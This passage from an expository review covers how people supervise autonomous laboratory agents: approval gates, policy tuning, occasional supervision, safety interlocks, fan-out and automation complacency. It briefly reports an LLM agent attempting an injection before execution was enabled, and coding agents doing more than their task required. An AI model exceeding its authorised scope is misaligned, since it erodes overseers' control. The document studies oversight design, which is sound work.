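An occasional supervisor sets the goal and the limits, leaves the agent to run, and returns when called or at an agreed time, whereas the scientist at Brookhaven took part in the experiment throughout. Occasional supervision can save far more human time than approving actions one at a time, but nobody is watching when something goes wrong.

### Planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening, learning

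Engineers worked on this arrangement long before learning agents existed. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, which people could not always steer continuously from the surface. In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), he described five roles for a human who supervises a machine through a computer. In an overnight run at a microscope, they would look like this:

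1. *Planning*: the scientist decides what to find out and which risks to the sample are acceptable.
2. *Teaching*: the scientist turns the plan into instructions, such as a scalarizer, an acquisition function and a budget of 500 spectra.
3. *Monitoring*: the scientist checks the learning curve and the map of measured points from time to time.
4. *Intervening*: the scientist stops the run or takes over when the job is done or something has failed.
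5. *Learning*: the scientist uses the experience to plan the next run better. (This is the human's learning, not the agent's.)

Policy tuning resembles the teaching role, except that the operator does it while the agent is working. Sheridan's scheme allows for this, because a supervisor who intervenes can return to teaching and give the computer new instructions.

A learning agent's choices depend on every measurement taken since the supervisor left as well as on its instructions, which makes its behavior harder for a returning supervisor to understand. Sheridan's computers mostly carried out what people had taught them, so the supervisor could compare their behavior with the instructions. To understand a learning agent's next step, the supervisor also needs the experimental trace and the current model.

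### A chemical screen with limits approved once

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried this arrangement at the University of Toronto. They wanted to find the best oxidant for turning p-toluidine into an azo dye. An agent built on a language model proposed a 28-well screen, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls. Chemists reviewed the screen and prepared the plate. The agent then ran the instrument that separated each sample into its components and measured their molecular masses.

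Before the campaign, the agent drafted a set of limits covering the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. A researcher approved these once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could choose and submit measurements without further approval. It had no direct access to the instrument, and software checked every request against the limits, the list of approved methods and the state of the equipment.

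The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. Over the campaign, it flagged two wells where the sample transfer had apparently failed and found that potassium permanganate produced far more dye than any other oxidant. Organic chemists confirmed its interpretation of the spectra.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution. The others were mostly scheduling conflicts, such as requests for wells already in the queue or for an instrument that another session was using. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes, so the checks had little or nothing to stop during the long unattended stretch. The checks also cannot detect chemically hazardous experiments.

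About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the database, bypassing the approval step. The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But people often return to a run because they want to change something, and they will work around the software if it doesn't let them. Software that enforces limits needs to let people amend them, record each change, and require approval again.

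The limit on injections also affected how the agent searched. Liu and colleagues ran the agent in 23 simulated campaigns, where each injection returned a stored measurement, with budgets of between 1 and 28 injections. With tight budgets, the agent typically measured the best well around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st injection. Liu and colleagues ran the largest budget only once, so this result may not be typical. If it is, a supervisor who sets a generous budget as a safety limit also tunes the policy, perhaps unintentionally.

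### Scales of laboratory autonomy

Several groups have tried to grade laboratories by how much they do without people, usually by analogy with the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes the BASE scale for large shared facilities such as synchrotrons and neutron sources. It has six levels:

- *Level 0, manual*: people do everything.
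- *Level 1, scripted*: the system follows a fixed list of commands, and carries on even if the sample has been destroyed.
- *Level 2, reflexive*: it adjusts the measurement according to a simple signal, for example to focus the beam.
- *Level 3, heuristic*: it interprets the data with a physical model as they arrive, and looks for features that the user has defined.
- *Level 4, supervisory*: it plans a campaign over many samples, and a human can veto major changes.
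- *Level 5, autonomous*: it forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its physical model without people.

To move from Level 2 to Level 3, a system must interpret its data in time for the result to affect the next measurement. An X-ray detector, for example, often records patterns that mean little until software converts them into a structure. Le Houx places most current systems at Level 2, including several that use Gaussian processes to choose where to measure. The agent that explored the MnPS₃ flake would probably belong there too, although it chose its own points for an entire run. A low level on this scale therefore does not mean that a person has to be present.

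Other scales define their levels differently. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, define five levels by who authorizes physical actions. At L3, a human authorizes key steps or handles exceptions, and at L4 the system chooses and runs experiments by itself within a predefined safe domain. The Toronto screen would fit L4, at least for its measurements. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, define four levels by the largest feedback loop an agent can complete without a compulsory human decision. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, use a scale from assisted operation (I) to full autonomy (V).

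Three of these papers grade the same system, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders.

| Scale | What the top level requires | Level given to A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| BASE (Le Houx) | Forming hypotheses and revising physical models without people | 5 of 5 |
| Laboratory levels (Wu and colleagues) | Full autonomy | IV of V |
| Molecular agents (Li and colleagues) | Choosing which scientific questions to pursue | L3 of L4 |

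The lower grades seem more accurate because people chose the materials that A-Lab tried to make. Le Houx's own definition of Level 5 includes forming the hypothesis, and elsewhere in the paper he calls that level "a theoretical horizon". A level number alone is of little help to a facility deciding what an agent may do overnight.

### The case for stopping at Level 4

Le Houx argues that shared facilities should aim for Levels 3 and 4 and leave Level 5 to laboratories that own their equipment. He notes that a visiting team may have only 48 to 96 hours of beam time, so it cannot spend a day letting an agent learn by trial and error. Each team also brings a different sample and setup, which makes it hard to predict what an unrestricted agent might do. An accident at one experiment station can be very expensive to repair and, in the worst case, can cause a loss of beam that affects other users.

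At Level 4, a person keeps a veto and remains accountable for the campaign. Le Houx also wants every agent to pass a test on a simulated beamline before it can control the real one. Experiments designed to find unknown kinds of failure would stay at Level 3, with a human checking surprising results.

The argument relies on judgement about trade-offs, and Le Houx gives no accident rates for different levels. It also overlaps with his proposal that hardware should block dangerous movements whatever the software commands. If that hardware works, it protects the station from both Level 4 and Level 5 agents. Two good reasons for a veto remain. An agent could waste scarce beam time on a worthless question, and someone should be responsible for the choice. But a facility might accept the risk of that waste when the sample is cheap and demand for the beam is low overnight.

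### Counting compulsory approvals

Two laboratories at the same level can still depend on people to very different degrees. Li and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a ratio alongside the level:

R = N_gate / N_decision

N_gate is the number of compulsory human decisions, and N_decision is the number of decisions that matter to the course of the work. A human decision counts as a gate only if the ordinary workflow cannot continue without it. Monitoring, later inspection, an emergency stop and the setting of initial limits don't count. If an agent makes 40 decisions that matter and has to wait for a human at 10 of them, R is 10/40, or 0.25.

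R depends heavily on what counts as a decision. At the Advanced Light Source, one operator approved a script with about 60 magnet settings per device. R is 1 if the whole script counts as one decision, but below 0.02, even for a single device, if each setting counts separately. The Toronto screen has an R of zero once the campaign is running, because its approval covered only the initial limits. Its R would be the same whether the researcher watched every injection or none.

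The ratio thus measures how often the agent has to wait, not how closely anyone supervises it. A gate before a harmless stage movement also counts the same as one before an irreversible reaction. Laboratories could make the ratio more useful by listing what each gate covers and how often people refused.

### Keeping an unattended agent within limits

When no person is present, an interlock is the final safeguard against dangerous commands, and it works best if it does not depend on the agent's software. For example, a limit switch that cuts power to a motor will prevent a collision even if the agent has misread the sample's position.

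Le Houx would make the facility responsible for these hardware limits. If an agent sends an unsafe command and the interlock fails to reject it, the fault lies with the facility. But he also proposes a formula that can give the opposite answer. It compares what happened with what the facility's simulator predicted:

Surprise = −ln P(outcome)

If the simulator gave a collision a probability of 10%, the surprise is 2.3, and at one in a million it is 13.8. If the surprise is above a set limit, the facility is liable because its simulator was misleading; otherwise, the user is liable for ignoring the warning. When the simulator predicted a collision that the interlock should have blocked, the user is liable under this rule but the facility is liable under the other. A facility that adopts the scheme would have to decide which rule takes precedence.

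Instead of refusing a command, software can correct it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses *control barrier functions* for this. Let h be the distance to a limit, positive while the system is safe. The software finds the command closest to the agent's that satisfies

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ sets how fast the system may approach the limit. Suppose a furnace must stay below 200 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. Here h is 200 minus the temperature, so the furnace may heat by at most 5 °C per minute at 150 °C and by 1 °C per minute at 190 °C. If the agent asks for 8 °C per minute at 150 °C, it gets 5. The experimental trace must record the 5, or the agent will learn what happens at a heating rate that the furnace never reached.

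This guarantee holds only if the equations describe the furnace correctly and the sensors work. *Safe-SDL* adds another layer, in which software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and checks it against the limits before the hardware moves. The framework is mostly conceptual and draws on examples from existing systems.

### Searching only where it seems safe

Interlocks prevent damage, but an agent that keeps triggering them gets little done. On an accelerator, tripping one can also interrupt the beam for all its users. *Safe Bayesian optimization* avoids most of these trips by restricting the search to settings that the agent has good reason to think are safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

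The agent uses one surrogate model for the reward and another for each quantity that must stay within bounds, such as the share of the beam lost on the walls of the pipe. It may try a setting x only if even a pessimistic estimate of the loss is acceptable:

μ_loss(x) + βσ_loss(x) ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 10 and β is 2. Setting A has a predicted loss of 6 with an uncertainty of 1, so its pessimistic estimate is 8 and the agent may try it. Setting B has a lower predicted loss of 5, but its uncertainty of 3 raises the estimate to 11, so the agent may not try it. Measurements at nearby settings may later reduce the uncertainty enough to allow B. The search begins at a setting that operators know to be safe and expands from there.

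In *Tuning particle accelerators with safety constraints using Bayesian optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues used a version of this method on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They also limited the size of each step, and tuned up to 16 settings subject to more than 200 constraints.

Safe search keeps a region closed until the model predicts with high confidence that it is safe, whereas the Dual-GP method closes a region when the model predicts poor data there. With safe search, the agent may never reach a better group of settings if an unsafe gap lies in between. It can also enter unsafe settings if losses rise abruptly where the kernel assumes a smooth change, because its pessimistic estimate can still indicate that those settings are safe. An unattended search therefore needs interlocks as well.

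### When the agent should call someone

A supervisor who has left relies on the software to detect problems. Le Houx has the system return control to a human when its model can't explain the data or its calculations can no longer keep up with the sample. He requires the total delay between a measurement and the response to be at most a tenth of the time in which the sample changes. If a crack grows by 1 micrometer per second and is viewed at a resolution of 100 nanometers, the sample changes every 100 milliseconds. The system must then respond within 10 milliseconds, but sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network takes 80 milliseconds.

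If a control loop is too fast for the computer, a human cannot take it over either. The instrument needs a safe default, such as closing the shutter or recording passively, and the alert to the supervisor should state that the default is already in effect. Returning control to a person makes more sense when the data are strange but nothing is urgent.

Strange data can come from a faulty detector as easily as from new physics. Le Houx would therefore count a surprising measurement as a possible discovery only if the beam intensity, detector and motors are all within their normal ranges. This check would have helped with some of the problems in earlier sections, but not with faults that the sensors cannot detect, such as a bent tip.

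The threshold for a call should also account for how many measurements the instrument takes. If the software calls whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations above normal, and the readings follow a bell curve, about one reading in 740 will trigger a call by chance. The Toronto agent, with 20 injections, would almost never raise a false alarm. The atomic force microscope, which took a measurement every 16 seconds, would take 1,800 in eight hours and wake its operator needlessly two or three times a night. The software could repeat a suspicious measurement before calling, if the sample can tolerate it.

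In the Toronto screen, the agent posted a request for the researcher when its first injection was refused. However, Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop, or a rule that pauses a campaign when something undesirable happens and waits for a person to decide. The run shows that an agent can work within fixed limits for hours, but not that it would have called for help at the right moment.

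### Repair from a distance

Some calls for human help concern a physical fault, such as a dropped vial, rather than a scientific decision. In many laboratories, someone then has to travel to the site. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, studied whether a person could fix such faults by steering the laboratory's robot arm while watching through a camera. They staged three faults: a transfer that had stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a vial that had fallen over.

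Six operators with little experience made 86 repair attempts using a SpaceMouse. In one mode, its knob controlled every movement of the arm. In the other, two of the three rotations were on separate keys, which made it harder to tilt the gripper by accident. The operators succeeded in 70.5% of attempts with everything on the knob and 80.4% with the separate keys. The difference, about four successes in 43 attempts, could easily be chance. Successful repairs took about 26 seconds less on average with the separate keys, and the evidence for this difference is somewhat stronger.

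Even in the better mode, about one attempt in five failed because the arm hit something, used too much force or reached too far. In a working laboratory, a failed repair could break the vial or knock over others nearby. Practice probably helps a lot. In another study, eight operators had to line up the arm's camera with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded in the first two attempts, and all did by the sixth. A laboratory could therefore require its remote supervisors to train on staged faults before going on call.

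Wu and colleagues also had an operator clean up a simulated chemical spill, sort glassware and throw away waste without entering the workspace, but they reported no success rate for this demonstration. In all these tests, the operator was ready at the controls and knew what had gone wrong. In a real repair, it also takes time to detect the fault, reach someone and work out what happened, and the researchers did not measure this. The system records the arm's movements, so a laboratory could in principle use repairs as training data, as robot-learning researchers do with takeovers.

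### Seventeen days at A-Lab

A-Lab is the best-known test of what happens when a laboratory interprets its own results with little supervision. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a run of 17 days in which it tried to make powders that calculations had predicted to be stable. For each target, it worked as follows:

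1. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, and another model proposed a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern.
3. Machine-learning models identified the phases in the pattern. An automated *Rietveld refinement*, which fits a calculated pattern to the measured one, then checked them and gave the share of each phase.
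4. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab counted a success.
5. If not, a learning algorithm used the phases it had found to propose a different recipe, until the target appeared or the recipes ran out.

For example, one route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed intermediates that left very little energy to drive the final reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, which raised the yield by about 70%.

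The paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, originally reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They examined 43 products, apparently the 41 plus two that people had finished by hand, and concluded that none was a new material. One problem was unreliable automated refinement. Another was that the predicted structures gave each element its own place in the crystal, although different elements often share places in real crystals. Many of the products were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

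The A-Lab team responded formally in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57. They then reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand. The new analysis, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 successes and left 4 inconclusive. The corrected paper replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in its title and reports 36 successes out of 57 (63%), although a summary line in one online copy still gives the old figures.

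In the correction, the researchers concede the critics' point about novelty but defend most of the syntheses. They can do both because they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. A robot that makes a known disordered compound has made something close to its target but has not discovered a new material. Learning also played a modest role. Recipes based on published syntheses produced 30 of the 36 successes, and recipes from the learning algorithm produced the other 6.

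### What a supervisor could have caught

A supervisor could have caught some of these errors during the run, but the most damaging ones were there before it began.

| Problem | When someone could have noticed | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| One target was in the training data | Before the run | Search the data and drop the target |
| Targets were not necessarily new to science | Before the run | Search the literature, or not claim novelty |
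| Predictions ignored disorder | Before the run | Include known disordered compounds in the comparison |
| Four diffraction patterns were ambiguous | When A-Lab counted a success | Ask for a different kind of measurement |
| Slow reactions held back 11 targets | After the first failed recipes | Grind the product again and heat it for longer |
| Ingredients evaporated in every attempt at one target | After the first failed recipes | Choose other ingredients |

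In Sheridan's terms, the problems in the top three rows were failures of planning and teaching. A person watching the robots around the clock would have seen nothing wrong, because A-Lab was doing what its designers had asked. Someone who knew the literature well might still have recognized a familiar pattern during the run, but this would have depended on luck and could not have served as a safeguard.

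A simple rule for the ambiguous patterns would have been to call a crystallographer whenever A-Lab was about to count a success, while the samples were still at hand for further tests. With 41 claimed successes in 17 days, that means two or three calls a day, which is much less work than reviewing all 353 recipes. The rule would miss cases in which the software overlooked a target, so the crystallographer should also check a few of the failures.

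Checking results early matters for the search as well as for the final count, because a false success ends work on its target. A-Lab also stores the reactions it has observed and uses them to skip recipes whose outcomes it infers from them. This can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%, but a misidentified phase could make it skip a recipe that would have worked. Szymanski and colleagues consider the automatic analysis generally reliable for the main phase and less so for mixtures.

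Besides catching errors, a supervisor can suggest ways to complete slow reactions. After the run, the researchers reground some failed products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. A-Lab could not do this itself, but a chemist who looked in every few days could have suggested it during the run.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, two laws deal directly with the supervision of machines that learn, although both leave out much of scientific research. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that they can change after the machine has left the factory. Manufacturers must design them so that:

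- the machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space
- software that performs a safety function can record data on its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe

The regulation also describes a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, such as a robot that carries samples between rooms. If a machine needs this function, a remote supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine, stop and restart it, or move it to a safe position. This is similar to an arrangement in which a person leaves and returns when called.

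The regulation excludes machinery specially designed and built for research and intended for temporary use in a laboratory. A rig that a university builds for one project may therefore be exempt, while a sample-handling robot that a company sells to many laboratories probably is not. The strictest duties, including an independent assessment before sale, apply to learning software that performs safety functions, such as keeping a robot arm away from people, rather than to an agent that only chooses the next measurement.

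Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. The degree of oversight must match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so the article does not require a person to approve every action.

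These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a laboratory writes to run its own microscope would normally qualify. A commercial coding agent, like the one VISION-CC runs on, probably would not, because its developer sells it for many purposes. But choosing where to take an X-ray measurement is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would usually not apply to that work either. For most of the experiments described so far, the laboratory or facility therefore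 decides how long an agent may run alone, subject to employers' general duty to keep their workers safe.

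## Speed, attention and error: how the arrangements compare

To decide how long an agent may run alone, a laboratory needs to know how quickly a person can correct it, how much of that person's time the arrangement takes, which errors people catch, and how much harm the agent does before they catch them. No study seems to have measured all of this for the three arrangements on one instrument. Some of it can be calculated, and research on plant operators, drone controllers and programmers gives some indication of how people would perform.

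### What a delay costs

Suppose an instrument takes one measurement every 2 seconds, or 1,800 an hour. If an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each one, every measurement takes 12 seconds and output falls to 300 an hour. If the operator instead leaves the agent running and spends 10 minutes changing its policy, the agent takes 300 measurements under the old policy before the new one applies.

Let t be the time per measurement, a the time per approval and D the time a policy change takes, all in seconds. Then

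output per hour with approval = 3,600/(t + a)

measurements under the old rule = D/t

| Time per measurement | Output per hour, no approval | Output per hour, 10-second approvals | Measurements during a 10-minute policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,800 | 300 | 300 |
| 16 seconds (the atomic force microscope run) | 225 | 138 | 38 |
| 5 minutes (a slow scanning probe image) | 12 | 11.6 | 2 |

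Approving every step cuts the fast instrument's output by five-sixths and the slow one's by about 3%. Slow policy changes also do the most harm on fast instruments. If a change took 22 minutes, the median at the Brookhaven beamline, the fast instrument would take 660 measurements under the old rule, at 2 seconds each.

Approving measurements in batches recovers much of the lost output. If an operator can check a list of 20 points in 30 seconds, the instrument finishes a batch every 70 seconds and takes about 1,030 measurements an hour. However, the agent must choose all 20 points before it has any results from that batch, so it learns less from each measurement.

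An operator who spots a bad policy can also pause the agent while changing the policy. The pause takes 10 minutes of instrument time but spares the sample further misdirected measurements. On a 50-by-50 grid, 300 such measurements would use up 12% of the points. If the sample is robust, it is better to let the agent continue, because the surrogate model can still learn from the extra data.

### The four measures side by side

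The next table uses the same 2-second instrument and assumes that an occasional supervisor alternates between 30 minutes away and 5 minutes at the instrument.

| | Approving every action | Policy tuning | Occasional supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a correction takes effect | None, because the instrument waits | 10 minutes, plus the time to notice the problem | Up to 30 minutes, plus the time for any policy change |
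| Human time per hour | 50 minutes | 10 minutes per change, plus monitoring | About 9 minutes |
| Errors it catches best | A command that looks wrong before it runs | A reward or search rule that gives poor results over many steps | A fault that sets off an alarm or shows clearly in the results |
| Errors it tends to miss | A bad rule behind commands that look reasonable one by one | A single harmful action | A wrong result that looks normal |
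| Bad measurements before the correction | None, if the operator refuses them | 300, plus any before the operator notices | 450 on average and 900 at most, plus 300 if the policy has to change |

The average of 450 assumes that faults are equally likely at any moment of the 30 minutes and that no alarm calls the supervisor back sooner.

The left-hand column describes an approval gate. Without one, an operator watching this instrument has less than 2 seconds to stop a measurement, so intervening in execution means little more than stopping the run.

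Counting bad measurements is a fair way to compare damage only when each does about the same harm. One collision between a tip and a surface can do more harm than 900 uninformative spectra, and neither a policy change nor a visit every half hour would prevent it. Every arrangement needs interlocks for such cases.

The table is also based on two doubtful assumptions: that the operator who approves 300 actions an hour examines each one, and that the returning supervisor quickly understands what has happened.

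### How many instruments one person can serve

If an instrument runs for 30 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of care, one person can serve about seven such instruments. Olsen and Goodrich call this number *fan-out* in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They calculate it from *neglect time* (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and *interaction effort* (IE), which is roughly the time a person spends on it before leaving it again.

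Fan-out = (IE + NT)/IE = (5 + 30)/5 = 7

One person spends 5 minutes at each of seven instruments and returns to the first after 35 minutes, just as its 30 minutes of unattended running end. This schedule requires the instruments to be identical and to need help in strict rotation. It also leaves the person no time to walk between instruments, remember what each one is doing or take a break.

In practice, two instruments may need help at once. If running and repair times are exponentially distributed with the same averages, and the person handles requests in order, a standard queueing calculation gives about 4.9 of seven instruments running at any moment, compared with 6 under perfect rotation. A call waits 8 minutes on average before the person responds. With four instruments, the average wait is under 3 minutes.

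Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to predictions of how many drones one operator could control in a simulation. This lowered the predicted number by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from loss of *situation awareness* (the operator no longer knew what was going on). Even when the operator only had to handle exceptions, the number fell by 36%. If laboratories lost capacity in the same proportions, the seven instruments would drop to four or five, or to two in the worst case.

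The formula also treats neglect time as a property of the machine, although the operator decides when to return to it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long a person believes it can. In a test of the new model, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. If an instrument can run alone for 30 minutes but the operator trusts it for only 15, fan-out drops to (5 + 15)/5 = 4. An operator who trusts it for an hour returns to a machine that has been idle or producing poor data for half that time.

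Fan-out can also rise without any scientific gain. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next problem, so its neglect time goes up. They also warn that measures of current progress can mislead, because a robot may move quickly towards its target while entering a dead end. An agent stuck in one region while its uncertainty curve falls smoothly would also look safe to neglect. A laboratory should therefore measure neglect time by the quality of the data, not by how long the software runs without an error message.

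### Ten thousand commands a second

In the fastest experiments, nobody can approve actions or tune the policy during the run. A *tokamak*, for example, is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, in short experiments called discharges. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement but makes it unstable, so it drifts up or down ever faster unless coils push it back. According to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), instabilities can grow within milliseconds.

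Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained an agent to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The agent reads 92 sensor values and sends voltages to 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. A person who needed a quarter of a second to react would be 2,500 commands behind, so in practice people can correct the agent only between discharges.

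The agent does its learning beforehand, in 1,000 parallel copies of a simulator, and its policy then stays fixed during the discharge. People decide in advance what shape, position and current the plasma should have at each moment. They also design the reward, which has separate parts for such things as the accuracy of the shape and the current. If xᵢ is the score for part i and wᵢ its weight, the total is

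Reward = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

Suppose three equally weighted parts of the reward score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. With α = 0 the reward is their average, 0.70, so the agent can score quite well while neglecting the third part. With α = −5 the reward is 0.23, close to the worst score, so the agent gains most by improving the third part. Changing α is policy tuning, but it takes effect only after more training. Tracey and colleagues cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less, which shortens the wait for a correction. The software does not calculate the reward during a discharge, so an operator could not watch it even if there were time.

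Corrections between discharges can still prevent many failures. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of JET, a large tokamak in England. Over about a decade, better discharge plans there cut the rate of *disruptions* (losses of plasma control) from about 15% to below 4%.

On EXL-50U, a tokamak operated by the Chinese company ENN, 95 of 251 discharges in one period ended in disruption, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of the identified causes. Xing and colleagues let a learned controller take over control of the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimeters, about as good as the conventional controller's, and it drove the coils less hard. The tests are useful for comparing two automatic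 controllers on a real machine, but they include too few discharges to show whether the learned one prevents disruptions.

*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a more flexible controller, also tested on TCV. In simulation, a single network adapted in real time to many plasma shapes. That could allow changes during a discharge, but software would have to choose them.

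### Taking over after a quiet spell

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the routine work of an industrial process gives operators less practice, yet leaves them to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

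Two of her figures are relevant to laboratories. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. Operators who controlled a plant by hand also came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If a returning supervisor needed 15 minutes to understand a run before spending 5 minutes on it, each interaction would take 20 minutes and fan-out would fall from 7 to 2.5. An instrument with a good display may well be quicker to understand than a 1980s chemical plant, but the example shows that the staffing estimate depends heavily on how long it takes to understand a run.

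Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer decides faster, and uses more data, than the person can handle. The operator can then judge only at a "meta-level" whether the decisions seem acceptable. In policy tuning, the operator largely works within this limit, assessing the pattern of measurements and leaving individual choices to the agent.

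Later experiments tested how well people take over. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
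|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped when it worked and hurt when it failed. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that included a step from software that analyzes information to software that selects actions, with a tau of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over after a failure. The −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six, judging from the values for individual experiments.

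Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and none involved a learning agent at a scientific instrument. The closest may be Li, Wickens and colleagues' test of people controlling a simulated robot arm. Among the pooled experiments, it showed the strongest loss of situation awareness as automation increased, along with some of the clearest gains in routine work. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the selection of experiments as reasonable but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any fairly complex system. The findings are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be at a particular microscope.

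How people use the time that automation frees also affects their awareness. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers with either kind of automation lost situation awareness when they turned to other tasks. A person who serves seven instruments may lose it in the same way, because they are always switching between tasks.

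### Whether tuning keeps people alert

Policy tuning might prevent some of these problems because it gives the operator something to do besides watch. To choose a new energy band or acquisition function, the operator has to look at spectra and work out what the agent is doing. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions helps people stay aware of a system's state, and choosing rules might do the same.

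There are reasons to doubt it. An agent that selects its own measurements is past the point where their meta-analysis found that people had the most difficulty taking over. Setting an exploration parameter also gives little practice in positioning a probe or rescuing a damaged tip. And policy changes may be too rare to hold anyone's attention. The scientist at Brookhaven made about one timed change every two hours, though they talked with the agents a lot in between. The scientist did spot the wrong step size on the map, which fits the idea that active steering keeps people alert, but nobody compared the scientist with a passive observer.

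No study seems to have tested whether tuning keeps operators alert on a scientific instrument. In a simple test, some operators could tune the agent, some approve its actions and some only watch. After an hour, researchers would switch the agent off without warning and ask each operator to say which parts of the sample still needed attention and to choose the next 20 points by hand. If tuning keeps people alert, those who tuned should choose better points than those who watched.

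Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift. At a microscope, an operator could choose ten points by hand every hour. At 10 seconds per choice, this would take under two minutes and would also give the model a few measurements that the agent's rule did not select.

### When approval becomes a habit

People who must approve every action can be busy without paying attention. Most of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that edit files and write code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with such agents, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make a sensible decision. A few reports fall into both groups. Because the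 analysis covers only reported problems, it cannot show how often approval prevented them.

A string of approvals is therefore hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. This is a problem for software that relaxes its checks after repeated approvals, because a tired operator giving 300 approvals an hour could cause it to stop requesting them.

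Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. An agent at a microscope could likewise take 200 harmless spectra when the scientist wanted 20. Each spectrum would pass an approval gate, but a limit on the total would stop the agent.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving every step towards watching and stepping in. This may work better for a programmer, who can restore an old version of a file, than for an operator whose sample is irreplaceable.

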